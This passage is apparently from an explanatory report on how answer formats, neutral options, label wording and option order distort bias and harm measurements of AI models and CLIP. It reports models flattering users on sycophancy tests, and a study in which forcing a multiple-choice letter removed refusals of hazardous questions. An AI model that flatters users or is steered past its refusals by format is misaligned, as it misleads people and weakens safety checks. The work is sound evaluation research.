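Model A usually answers "unknown", but whenever it guesses, it follows the stereotype. Model B always guesses and is only slightly more likely to follow the stereotype than to contradict it. Which is better depends on the use. Model A gives far fewer unfounded answers about people, but anything that makes it answer "unknown" less often could reveal a strong bias. Readers can see this difference only if a report gives the share of "unknown" answers as well as the bias score.

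In 2021, none of the tested models answered more than 67.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly. Up to 77% of their wrong answers followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected from unbiased guessing. Individual crowdworkers answered 95.7% of a sample from the whole dataset correctly. These models are far behind those of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

A model could get a perfect score on the ambiguous questions by answering "unknown" to everything. The disambiguated passages guard against this because "unknown" is always wrong there. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of small language models, calls this kind of empty neutrality "vacuous neutrality" and examines a model's usefulness alongside its bias scores.

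The disambiguated passages also show whether models give the stereotyped answer even when the passage contradicts it. Accuracy was up to 3.4 percentage points lower when the correct answer contradicted the stereotype than when it agreed, and the gap exceeded five points for most models on questions about gender. This harm does not depend on the neutral option, because the passage states the answer.

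A bias score near zero does not prove that a model is unbiased. Each category has only about 25 templates, and stereotyped answers to some can cancel out the opposite answers to others. Parrish and colleagues also designed the questions for the English-speaking United States, so a low score provides little evidence about stereotypes elsewhere.

### Tests with only two answers

Other well-known bias tests leave out the neutral answer. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences, written by crowdworkers, that differ only in the words identifying a group. An invented example is "My grandfather forgot where he parked" and "My grandson forgot where he parked". *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) explains that the evaluator calculates the probability the language model assigns to each sentence, rather than asking it for an answer. The usual score is the percentage of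 pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher probability, and the ideal is 50%.

One sentence in a pair is nearly always more probable than the other, so even a tiny difference counts as a preference. A score of 50% could mean that the model is almost indifferent within every pair, or that it strongly favours the stereotype in half of them and strongly favours the alternative in the rest. A neutral option would not fit this format because no third sentence means "I have no preference". An evaluator could instead set a minimum difference and count smaller ones as ties.

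UnQover, the test introduced in *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (2020), is closer to BBQ. It also uses questions that the passage cannot answer, but it compares only the scores that a model assigns to the two people, neither of whom is a correct answer. Its metrics are meant to remove the effects of reasoning errors, so that a model's general habit does not look like a stereotype.

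Suppose a model gives "unknown" a probability of 96%, the stereotyped person 3% and the other person 1%. BBQ records a correct answer, because "unknown" is the model's output. UnQover ignores "unknown" and finds that the model favours the stereotyped person by three to one. Like the top-1 rule in the CLIP tests, BBQ counts only the highest-scoring label, while UnQover uses the scores of labels that ranked lower.

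Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that UnQover probably detects biases that BBQ misses. They chose the stricter measure because a difference in scores may never affect what a user reads. BBQ is the better choice for an evaluator who wants to know how often a finished product will accuse someone without evidence. UnQover is more useful to a developer who plans to change the model or the list of answers, since a hidden difference in scores may then start to affect which answer the model gives.

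### Removing or rewording "unknown"

An evaluator could connect the two approaches by deleting "unknown" from BBQ's ambiguous questions and comparing the model's answers with and without it. Without "unknown", the model would have to name one of the two people. If the odds between the two people stayed constant, *d* would not change. Model A from the earlier example would then give a stereotyped answer every time, and its bias score would rise from 10% to 100%. Model B's score would stay at 10%, because it never answered "unknown".

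The prediction for Model A is risky because it extends the pattern in 10% of the answers to the other 90%. Bishop's findings about people who choose the middle answer also suggest caution. With language models, removing an option from a prompt can also change the relative odds of the remaining options. The evaluator would have to run the prompt with and without the option to test the prediction.

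The wording of the neutral answer may also matter. Parrish and colleagues drew it at random from ten expressions, including "cannot be determined" and "not known", so that the results would not depend too heavily on the word "unknown". An evaluator can split the results by expression to check whether a model picks some more readily than others. A model that picks "cannot be determined" but avoids "not known" would have different harm rates on two tests that word the neutral answer differently.

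## Listed options compared with open answers

An evaluator can remove only the "unknown" option from a test, or remove the whole list and have a grader sort open-ended answers. If removing the list changes the results, either the list was influencing the answers or the grader sorts them differently.

A list of options can remind people of answers they would never have volunteered, and it can exclude answers that aren't on it. Suppose a survey asks people what worries them most and lists crime, inflation and pollution. Someone who hasn't thought about pollution for months may choose it because it's on the list. Someone whose main worry is a sick parent may also choose it, because they assume the question is about public problems. Each adds one to the count for pollution, so a reader can't tell them apart from the results.

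### Open and closed survey questions

Schuman and Presser (1979) ran experiments comparing *closed* survey questions, which list the possible answers, with *open* ones. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) gives the details. In one experiment, respondents said what they would most prefer in a job. Some picked one of five answers from a card, while others answered in their own words.

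| Answer | Picked from the card | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Anything else | about 1% | nearly 60% |

The most common open answers outside the five categories were about satisfaction or liking the job (17.0%), pleasant work (15.4%) and working conditions (14.9%). Many people shown the card would presumably have said the same, but had to choose the nearest option, probably "accomplishment". People seem to have chosen "advancement" more because the card reminded them of it. Hardly anyone volunteered it, but one person in six chose it from the card.

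Part of the gap may come from how the researchers sorted the open answers. Their closest category to "accomplishment" was "stimulating work", and a person can feel that a job is important without finding it stimulating. Schuman and Presser therefore ran two more experiments with a new card of options based on what people had said in the open version. The new options covered only 58% of the open answers, and the two formats still gave different percentages for the categories they shared.

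The format also affected comparisons between groups. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference. In the later experiments, people with more education were less likely to choose job security from the card, but the open answers showed no clear pattern. A disparity can therefore appear in only one format, even when the same researchers ask comparable samples the same question.

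Schuman and Presser found a larger reminder effect when they asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. "To think for themselves" was chosen by 61.5% of people who saw it in a list and mentioned by 4.6% of those who answered without a list.

In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. They gave some of them a list of only problems that people rarely volunteer: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. Just over 2% of people named any of the four without the list, but 60% of those given the list chose one of them, even though the question invited them to name a different problem if they preferred. An evaluator who adds "other" to a list therefore shouldn't expect the same answers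 as an open question would produce.

A review by Rosenfeld Media quotes Schuman and Presser's book as saying that the results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions", but also that abandoning open questions would be a serious mistake. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-made closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. One possible reason is that open answers can be vague. Someone who wants "a good job" may be thinking of the pay or of the work itself, and a card listing both would make them choose.

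### What people infer from a scale

A set of options can shift answers even when it leaves nothing out and mentions nothing surprising. *Response scales* (Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues, 1985) describes an experiment in which 132 adults reported how long they watched television each day. One version of the scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than 2½ hours", and the other from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours". Both scales cover every amount of viewing and have a boundary at 2½ hours, so the share of people above that boundary should be about the same.

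The share was 16.2% on the low scale and 37.5% on the high scale. With so few respondents, the 21-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

Schwarz and colleagues (1991) explain that people take the middle of a scale to represent average behaviour and the ends to represent the extremes. Few people know exactly how much television they watch, so someone who thinks their viewing is ordinary will look for a category near the middle. On the high scale, that means reporting between three and four hours.

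A grader who rates the severity of harmful outputs could make the same inference. If five of the six points on the scale describe serious harm, a mild insult may get a higher rating than it would on a scale with several points for minor offences. Graders would be less likely to do this if each point had a written example, because they could compare the output with the example instead of guessing what is typical.

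### The same test items with and without options

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared the two formats on language models after noticing that some software had been removing the options by accident. The preregistered main study was about *scaffolds*, programs that call a model several times to complete one task. Gringras tested the February 2026 versions of six models from different companies, with and without three kinds of scaffold, which produced 60,112 scored evaluations.

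The questions came from four sets. BBQ tests for stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined into one set, test whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that look dangerous. The fourth set measures sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. In a typical item, a user describes their political views and then asks the model for its opinion on a related issue.

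Without a scaffold, 75.9% of the answers were safe by the standards of these tests. Two of the scaffolds lowered the figure by less than one percentage point. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call. This scaffold lowered the figure to 68.6%, and the drop was statistically significant in all 18 specifications that Gringras tried.

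The final call included the original question with its options, but the calls in between almost never did. In 150 runs that Gringras recorded, markers such as "(A)" appeared in none of the inputs to the first of these calls, three to the second and five to the third, although not all of the 150 questions had options to begin with. The model was therefore answering open questions during these calls, while the evaluator thought the test was multiple-choice.

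Gringras then put the options back into every call for 200 questions. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. The new version also told the model to consider the options, so the recovery may not come entirely from seeing them.

Gringras ran a separate experiment to study the format directly, using 220 items, each in a multiple-choice and an open version. Five of the models answered every item in both versions, giving 4,400 results. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but did not register it, and treats the findings as exploratory. The table shows the share of answers that were safe or, in the last two rows, correct.

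| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| *BBQ* | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The failure rate on *BBQ* fell from 5.7% to 0.8%, about a seventh of the original rate. The change in score looks small because the scores were already high. The failure rate on the sycophancy test fell by 20 percentage points, but this was only three-tenths of the original rate.

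About four-fifths of the improvement on *BBQ* came from questions that the passage does answer, where "unknown" counts as a mistake. In another of Gringras's experiments, the models answered "unknown" to 9.4% of such questions under ordinary conditions. Many of the multiple-choice failures may therefore have occurred because the models saw "unknown" listed and chose it needlessly. If so, removing the list made the models more willing to give a correct answer but did little to reduce stereotyping.

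Gringras suggests that models agree with the user more often on the sycophancy test when the agreeable answer is listed as an option. Another reason may be that none of the listed options is a balanced reply, while an open answer can present both sides of an issue, which a grader might well accept as independent. Answer length does not explain the result, since sycophantic and independent open answers were equally long on average.

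The models differed greatly:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 resists flattery best in the multiple-choice version and Opus does in the open version, each by 15 points, so the model an evaluator would recommend depends on the format. Gringras built the study's software mainly with Opus, which is a reason to want an independent replication. But the average change for the other four models is 16 points, so the overall effect does not depend on Opus.

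Scores on MMLU fell instead when the options were removed, probably because recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it. Part of the fall is an artifact, because some questions made little sense without their options, and a few models replied by asking for the missing information. When Gringras left out three items whose wording referred to the options, the gap in answers without a scaffold shrank from 8.8 points to 6.0. The test of facts about AI had only ten items, so its change of −1.0 point is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

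### The effect of the scoring method

None of these gaps can be attributed to the format alone, because Gringras scored the two versions differently. For multiple choice, a program extracted the chosen letter and compared it with an answer key. For open answers, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the text using instructions written for each test. A lenient judge would raise the open scores even if the models behaved the same way in both formats.

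Some evidence counts against this explanation. A second model checked 30 open answers to *BBQ* and found no cases of leniency. The open scores on MMLU also fell, which would be surprising if the judge had accepted almost anything. But the judge had different instructions for each test, so it could have been strict about academic questions and lenient about opinions. The sycophancy test has the largest gap and is the hardest to judge, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a polite, balanced answer is flattery.

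An evaluator could separate the two causes with a third version of each item that shows the options but asks for a free-text answer. The judge would score these answers in the same way as those from the open version. Any difference between these two versions would come from seeing the options, while any difference between the third version and ordinary multiple choice would come from having to pick a letter and from the scoring. As another check, Gringras recommends having people rescore the open answers without knowing which model wrote them.

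Gringras's experiment showed that the format matters more than the number of calls. Each item ran both in a single call and through a scaffold that passed the full question to several calls and combined their answers. In the multiple-choice version, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct with either method. In the open version, the total was 843 with a single call and 837 with the scaffold.

A model's final answer can still get worse when intermediate calls lack the options. In the main study, map-reduce raised DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous *BBQ* questions from 2.7% to 28.9%, although it scored 100% on the open items. The final call still had to choose from the list, using notes from calls that did not include it. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average over all the models hardly changed.

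### Hazardous knowledge and refusal

Changing the format moved sycophancy scores by 20 points, and it can eliminate refusals of hazardous questions. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on a widely used set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave the models each question in its original form and as an open question without options.

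The models refused a substantial share of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, even those that Llama usually refused in open form. In multiple-choice form, they answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused. A correct multiple-choice answer therefore did not indicate whether the model would refuse the same question in open form.

This is a problem only if someone reads the score as a measure of safe behaviour. Such tests were designed to measure hazardous knowledge, and for that purpose a format without refusals is an advantage, because a model that refused half the questions would get a low score even if it knew the answers. A model that does badly because it lacks the knowledge is reassuring whether or not its refusals work. But a high score does not show that a model would share what it knows, and two models with the same score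 may behave very differently when a user asks them an open question.

A multiple-choice letter gives a user much less information than a written explanation, so a model that picks one has not necessarily done the harm that a refusal is meant to prevent. Epifantsev and colleagues also measured refusals differently in the two formats. They looked for typical refusal phrases in the open answers and for anything other than a letter in the multiple-choice ones. This could distort the exact rates, but it hardly explains a change from refusing most of the time to almost never refusing. It is less certain that the pattern is as strong in much larger models.

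### Emotions without labels

Removing the list of options can change the size of a bias and even reverse its direction. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025) showed pictures to seven models and asked which emotion each picture would evoke. Most of the pictures came from collections with eight labels, four positive (amusement, awe, contentment and excitement) and four negative (anger, disgust, fear and sadness). They measured each model's bias by comparing how often it gave a positive emotion for a negative picture with how often it gave a negative emotion for a positive one.

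All the models leaned towards positive emotions when the prompt listed the labels, but every model except GPT-4o leaned towards negative ones when it didn't. An evaluator who tested only with listed labels would worry about missed distress, while one who tested only without them would worry about distress being detected where there is none.

Bhattacharyya and Wang left the list of labels out of the prompt but still used it for grading, because they had to match each open answer to a label before comparing it with the correct label. They used a language model to turn each answer and each label into an embedding, then assigned the answer to the most similar label, as in CLIP's zero-shot classification.

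The reversal may therefore come from the sorting as well as from the models. Suppose a model answers "nostalgia", a mixed feeling that is not on the list. If its embedding is slightly closer to "sadness" than to "contentment", the answer counts as negative. A few common words like this could make a model score as more negative than its answers would seem to a reader. People could check for this by sorting the original words into positive, negative and mixed. All seven models also did worse without the labels, which is unsurprising because the labels told them which distinctions the test was making.

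### Political questionnaires

A similar dispute arose over the political opinions of language models. Many researchers had measured these opinions with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements about politics and society. People respond on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral answer. The scores placed each model at a precise point on a political map.

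Paul Röttger and colleagues challenged this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found that most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the four answers. Without that pressure, the models gave substantially different answers. The answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice, and changed again when the models could respond in open text. The models are now old, but the objection applies any time someone presents a forced answer to a questionnaire as a settled opinion.

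Later research moved towards tasks that resemble ordinary use. In 2025, Röttger and colleagues released IssueBench, a set of about 2.5 million realistic requests for help with writing about 212 political issues. They found that models often favoured one side and that different models tended to have similar biases. Political bias therefore also appeared without a questionnaire, in the kinds of text that people actually ask for.

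*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests for language models, describes the trade-off more generally. Tests with fixed answers are easy to run at scale and score automatically, but may not reflect how a model behaves in use. Open conversations and simulated tasks are more realistic and can reveal subtler biases, but are harder to standardise, score and repeat.

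### Associations that survive a change of format

Some results don't depend on the answer format. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, Saim and Jiang (2026) asked models to play 50 fictional characters in 500 social situations. In each situation, the model had to choose one of three options for the character: fake an emotion, work on their feelings until the emotion was real, or show what they already felt.

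With GPT-5.4, conscientious and emotionally stable characters more often chose to work on their feelings. The correlation with conscientiousness was about 0.6, whether the personality scores came from people's ratings of the character or from a questionnaire the model filled in as the character. Saim and Jiang then repeated the test without the forced choice, asking the model to rate how likely the character was to respond in each of the three ways. The correlations broadly kept the same direction.

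This is evidence that forced-choice questions don't create every pattern found with them. It also fits what Schuman and Presser called "form-resistant correlation", the assumption that changing a question may shift the overall percentages but leave the relationships between answers and other characteristics intact. Kalton and Schuman consider this assumption often reasonable but not always true, and the preferences of men and women in the job experiment are one exception. If the assumption held for an AI evaluation, changing the format would affect disparities between groups less than harm rates.

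Saim and Jiang's test is fairly weak, however, because the three options were still listed when the model rated them, so it could not give an answer outside the list. For example, neither version let the model answer that the character would leave the room. Results from the two versions can also agree in direction but differ greatly in size. A stronger test would let the model write what the character does next and then sort the responses.

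### Whether open answers only postpone the sorting

A grader still has to sort open answers before anyone can count them, so a sceptic could argue that the categories influence the grader instead of the model. In Bhattacharyya and Wang's study, for example, the scoring still used the eight labels they had removed from the prompt.

Gringras provides strong evidence for this argument. The main study's refusal tests used open answers, and an earlier version of the paper scored them with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. Gringras later had a model judge score all 11,622 answers, as the registered plan required. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement.

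The paper had five exploratory findings that depended on these scores. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. It showed a 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek on one measure of how firmly the model held its boundaries, while the judge found a 3.6-point rise. It also suggested that information leaked between a scaffold's calls in 39.3% of cases, compared with the judge's 4.4%. One reason is that models in scaffolds write long passages of reasoning, which the keyword program wrongly scored as partial compliance. Only the finding that map-reduce reduces needless refusals was about the same under both methods, at −15.3 and −13.7 points.

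The grader still influences the results when a model replaces keywords. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed well with the first, matching it on 94.7% of 3,451 scored rows. But when GPT-5.2 scored a smaller sample, its kappa was 0.93 for *BBQ*, where there is a letter to read, and only 0.49 for refusals. The refusal figure is based on about 50 answers, and the sample contained more long answers than usual.

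Even so, it matters when the sorting happens, because a list in the prompt can change what the model says, while a list the grader applies afterward changes only how the answer is counted. If a model picks "B" from four options, its choice doesn't show what it would have said without them. An evaluator who discovers a bad category can sort a written paragraph again. Gringras could correct four findings because the answers were still available to score.

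Graders can also add categories after reading the answers. Schuman and Presser learned from respondents' own answers that people care about pleasant work, which they would not have learned from the card. An evaluator who reads a sample of open answers before fixing the categories may likewise find an unanticipated harm that a closed test would have split among its existing labels. Graders lose this advantage if they start with a fixed list and must fit every answer into it.

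Schuman and Presser's solution was to start with open questions and build the closed list from the answers. To apply this to a language model, an evaluator would collect open answers, write options that cover most of them, and check whether the closed version gives similar percentages. One round may not be enough, since Schuman and Presser's own second attempt left 42% of the open answers uncovered. A new model's answers also may not fit the options written for an old one, in which case the evaluator would have to collect open answers again.

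The two formats also suit different products. A program that sorts job applications into "invite" and "reject" makes the model choose from a list, so a closed test with the same two options measures what applicants will experience. An open test of that program might produce paragraphs of text that applicants would never see. An open test is better suited to a chatbot that gives career advice, because the chatbot's harm rate on a list of two options is weak evidence of how harmful its written advice is.

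## Wording, order and formatting of the same options

An evaluator who chooses a closed test must still decide how to word, order and format the options in the prompt. These choices can change the measured harm rate even when the options mean almost the same thing in every version.

### Near-synonyms and sentence templates

OpenAI's face test grouped "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person" as crime labels, but they are different accusations. A thief has stolen something, while "criminal" doesn't specify the crime. "Suspicious person" only describes how someone appears, and might be a fair label for a man trying car doors at night. CLIP also learned these phrases from different captions. It may associate "thief" with pictures of masks and crowbars and "criminal" with police photographs, while "suspicious person" includes the word "person", which fits any portrait.

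When Birhane and colleagues gave CLIP all three labels, it chose "suspicious person" far more often than the other two. If "thief" had been the only harmful label on their list, the harm rate would probably have been much lower than the 86.6% they found, and it could not have been higher.

The sentence around the label matters too. The text encoder processes the whole sentence, so changing "a photo of" to "a portrait of" can raise one label's cosine more than another's, and even a small shift can change which label ranks first. For ordinary object recognition, Radford and colleagues averaged each label's embedding over many templates, which makes the result depend less on any one sentence. An evaluator can do the same with harmful labels.

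### Choosing the opposite label

The wording of the harmless label matters just as much. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP with pairs of labels, so it had to assign every photograph to one of the two. The pairs included "criminal" and "innocent person", "drug dealer" and "pedestrian", "convict" and "exoneree", and "gorilla" and "person".

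The labels "innocent person", "exoneree" and "pedestrian" differ in how strongly they compete with "criminal". A photograph can show that someone is a pedestrian but not that they are innocent, and few captions mention innocence. "Exoneree", which means someone a court has cleared after a conviction, is a rare word and is also related to crime. Suppose a street photograph has a cosine of 0.220 with "criminal", 0.210 with "innocent person" and 0.235 with "pedestrian". The evaluator records a harm if the opposite is "innocent person" but not if it is "pedestrian". For a studio portrait, "pedestrian" might be a weaker rival than "innocent person".

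The opposite label also limits how large a disparity the test can find. Ali and colleagues measure disparity as the largest difference between any two groups in the share of photographs that receive a given label. If the opposite fits so well that no group's harm rate exceeds 2%, or so badly that no group's rate is below 98%, the disparity can't exceed two percentage points. A small disparity may therefore mean only that the pair was too easy or too hard.

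For one photo collection, Flickr30K, they dropped the pairs on which CLIP showed no disparity, so that these would not distort the average. That makes some sense when comparing methods for reducing bias, because no method can reduce a gap of zero. But it raises the average disparity for the unmodified model, and it would hide any new gap that a method created in the dropped pairs. A more direct test of difficulty would keep "criminal" fixed and pair it with several opposites.

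### Label length, frequency and calibration

With language models, evaluators sometimes score a label by the probability that the model would write it next. Models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a label with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ is a product:

P(label) = P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁).

A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each at most 1, so long labels tend to get low probabilities whatever they mean. One remedy is to take the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number of tokens, to get an average probability per token, but this favours labels with predictable endings. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows both problems on a set of questions sorted by topic. Llama 3.1 8B chose "Health" and "Sports" too often with the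 plain product, and "Business & Finance" too often with the average, because "Finance" is almost certain to follow "Business &".

A second remedy corrects for a model's tendency to write certain labels whatever the input is. *Contextual calibration*, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures each label's probability after an input with no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. The evaluator then divides the label's probability for the real input by this baseline. A common word such as "good" has a high baseline, so it needs a higher probability for the real input to be chosen.

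The choice of remedy can decide whether an evaluator records a harm. Suppose a language model reads a description of a man at a bus stop and has to label him "criminal", which is one token, or "innocent person", which is two. These invented numbers show four ways to score the same output:

| Score | "criminal" | "innocent person" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 0.04 | 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081 | criminal |
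| Average per token | 0.04 | √0.0081 = 0.09 | innocent person |
| Plain probability ÷ baseline | 0.04 / 0.02 = 2 | 0.0081 / 0.0036 = 2.25 | innocent person |
| Average per token ÷ baseline | 0.04 / 0.02 = 2 | 0.09 / 0.06 = 1.5 | criminal |

The third score favours the longer label because that label's advantage over the baseline compounds with each token. Here the advantage averages a factor of 1.5 per token, which becomes 2.25 over two tokens and would become about 7.6 over five.

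Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend the fourth score. One of their tests was Banking77, in which a model sorts customer questions into 77 categories with names such as "card delivery estimate". They measured macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives every category equal weight. With five examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.8 with plain probabilities, 36.3 with the average per token, 0.1 with calibration alone and 59.5 with both corrections. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 36.2 with plain probabilities and 56.6 with both corrections, so a larger model did not solve the problem.

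The combined correction also lowered the smaller model's score from 83.8 to 78.0 on a news dataset with only four categories, probably because the examples in the prompt had already shown the model the possible labels. The correction requires the probability of every label, which many commercial models do not provide.

A related problem is *surface-form competition*, a term Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2021. Different strings that express the same idea compete for probability, even if only one of them is on the evaluator's list. For example, a model's probability for the idea that someone stole a wallet might be split between "thief" (10%), "robber" (15%) and "pickpocket" (15%). If "thief" is the only one of these on the list, the evaluator sees 10% instead of 40%. Dividing by a baseline, measured with no real input, helps if "thief" loses a similar share to its synonyms in both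 cases, because the loss then cancels out.

Correcting for each answer's baseline probability can remove an apparent finding. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) adapted a separate copy of a small language model to each participant's browsing history, then checked whether its answers to 36 knowledge questions moved closer to that person's. When they scored answers by average probability per token, the share of matching answers rose by 5.0 percentage points. When they also corrected for the baseline, the share fell by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points, because the apparent gain had come from a preference for generic answers.

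Corrected and uncorrected scores suit different purposes. If a product outputs its most probable label, the uncorrected probability determines what users see, so a bias towards short insults does real harm. Calibrated scores are better for measuring how strongly the model associates a particular description with crime.

### Position and letter

Multiple-choice options usually come in alphabetical order, so the letter D is also the last position. In a 50-question test, *PageRecall*, a 2026 system for answering questions about scientific papers, chose A and B eight times each, C 12 times and D 22 times. *PageRecall* (2026) notes that a single ordering cannot distinguish a preference for the letter D from a preference for the last option. To separate them, an evaluator can print the letters in a different order, such as with D at the top. A model that prefers the letter will then choose the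 top option more often, while one that prefers the last position will choose the bottom option more often.

In 2024, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options could change a model's accuracy substantially. They suspected that models rely on position when they are uncertain which of the leading options is best. Zheng and colleagues, also in 2024, varied letters and positions separately and concluded that the main cause was a preference for the letters themselves.

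Not all later results agree with that conclusion. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), three models had to pick the correct answers to legal questions without seeing the questions. Their preferences depended mainly on position and secondarily on the letters. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote their own multiple-choice questions, and removing the letters made them put the correct answer first more often. Writing a question is a different task from answering one, but the result suggests that removing the letters may not remove the bias.

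The order of the options can matter a great deal even when they have no letters. Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, asked Llama 3.2 11B Vision whether a picture supported a statement ("entailment"), contradicted it or left it open ("neutral"). The model chose "entailment" for 57.1% of items when the prompt listed it first and for 82.7% when the prompt listed it last. Accuracy changed much less, from 44.5% to 41.3%. If one of the three labels had been an insult, reordering them could have raised its rate by 26 percentage points with little change in accuracy.

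Stronger models are usually more stable when the correct answer moves. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took MMLU's academic questions and moved the correct answer to A, B, C and D in turn. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. The answer's letter and position changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

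| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap in most cases, and Li and colleagues say that models that reason at length before answering are nearly immune. But GPT-5.2's figure of 20.8 in Chinese shows that evaluators can't assume that a small gap in English means a small gap in another language.

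MMLU questions have correct answers, so the order of the options should have little effect on a capable model's choice. Many questions about harm have no correct answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found in 41 open models that answers changed with the order mostly when the two leading options had similar probabilities. Tests that make a model choose between two people without evidence, or between two labels that fit poorly, are therefore likely to be more sensitive to order than MMLU.

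### What counterbalancing can hide

The standard remedy is *counterbalancing*, presenting each option equally often in each position and averaging the results. With many options, evaluators can use a Latin square, a set of orderings in which every option appears once in every position. *CCD-Bench* (2025), a test of cultural preferences with ten options per question, used this method with 17 models. For nine of the ten cultures, the models chose that culture's answer somewhat more often when it came first, but each culture's answer came first about equally often.

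Averaging makes the comparison between options fair, but it discards information about how the model chose. In the earlier story of the missing wallet, the only suspects are an old man and a young man. The evaluator asks many times who took it, with the suspects listed in each order, and allows no neutral answer.

| How the model chooses | Old man listed first | Young man listed first | Average share accusing the young man |
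|---|---|---|---|
| Always accuses the young man | Young man | Young man | 100% |
| Always picks the first option | Old man | Young man | 50% |
| Picks at random | Either | Either | 50% |

The second and third models get the same score. A report of "no disparity" would be accurate for both, but the second model's accusations depend entirely on the order of the names. In a product that always lists people by age, that model would always accuse the same age group.

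Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this pattern in recent models. They wrote 18 dilemmas with two defensible answers and gave each one to nine models 40 times, with the answers in each order 20 times. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time, so averaging the two orders gave an even split between the two sides.

They summarised each model's answers with an index of how consistently it picks the same side of a dilemma. If *P* is the share of answers that favour one side of a dilemma, the index is the average of 2 × |*P* − 0.5| over all the dilemmas. The index is 1 if the model always picks the same side of each dilemma and 0 if its answers to every dilemma are evenly split. They also counted the dilemmas for which the model's most common answer letter was the same in both option orders.

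| Model and access | Same letter in both orders | Index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, little room for reasoning | 18 of 18 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 4 of 18 | 0.63 |
| Opus 4.8, subscription program | 11 of 18 | 0.34 |
| Opus 4.8, direct access | 7 of 18 | 0.66 |
| Opus 4.8, direct access with reasoning | 4 of 18 | 0.64 |

DeepSeek nearly always answered "B", whatever the options said, so an evaluator who had only the index from the first row would describe the model as almost perfectly neutral. When it could reason before answering, it took sides on most dilemmas. Won and colleagues treat the answers with reasoning only as evidence that the low index did not measure neutrality, not as the model's true values.

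Some matching letters occur by chance. If an indifferent model chooses at random 20 times in each order, the probability that both orders have the same majority letter is about 34%, or roughly 6 dilemmas out of 18. Opus's 11 matches are unlikely to be due to chance, but Claude Sonnet 5's 9 plausibly could be, so its case remains undecided. With only 18 dilemmas, the test can detect a strong habit but not a weak one.

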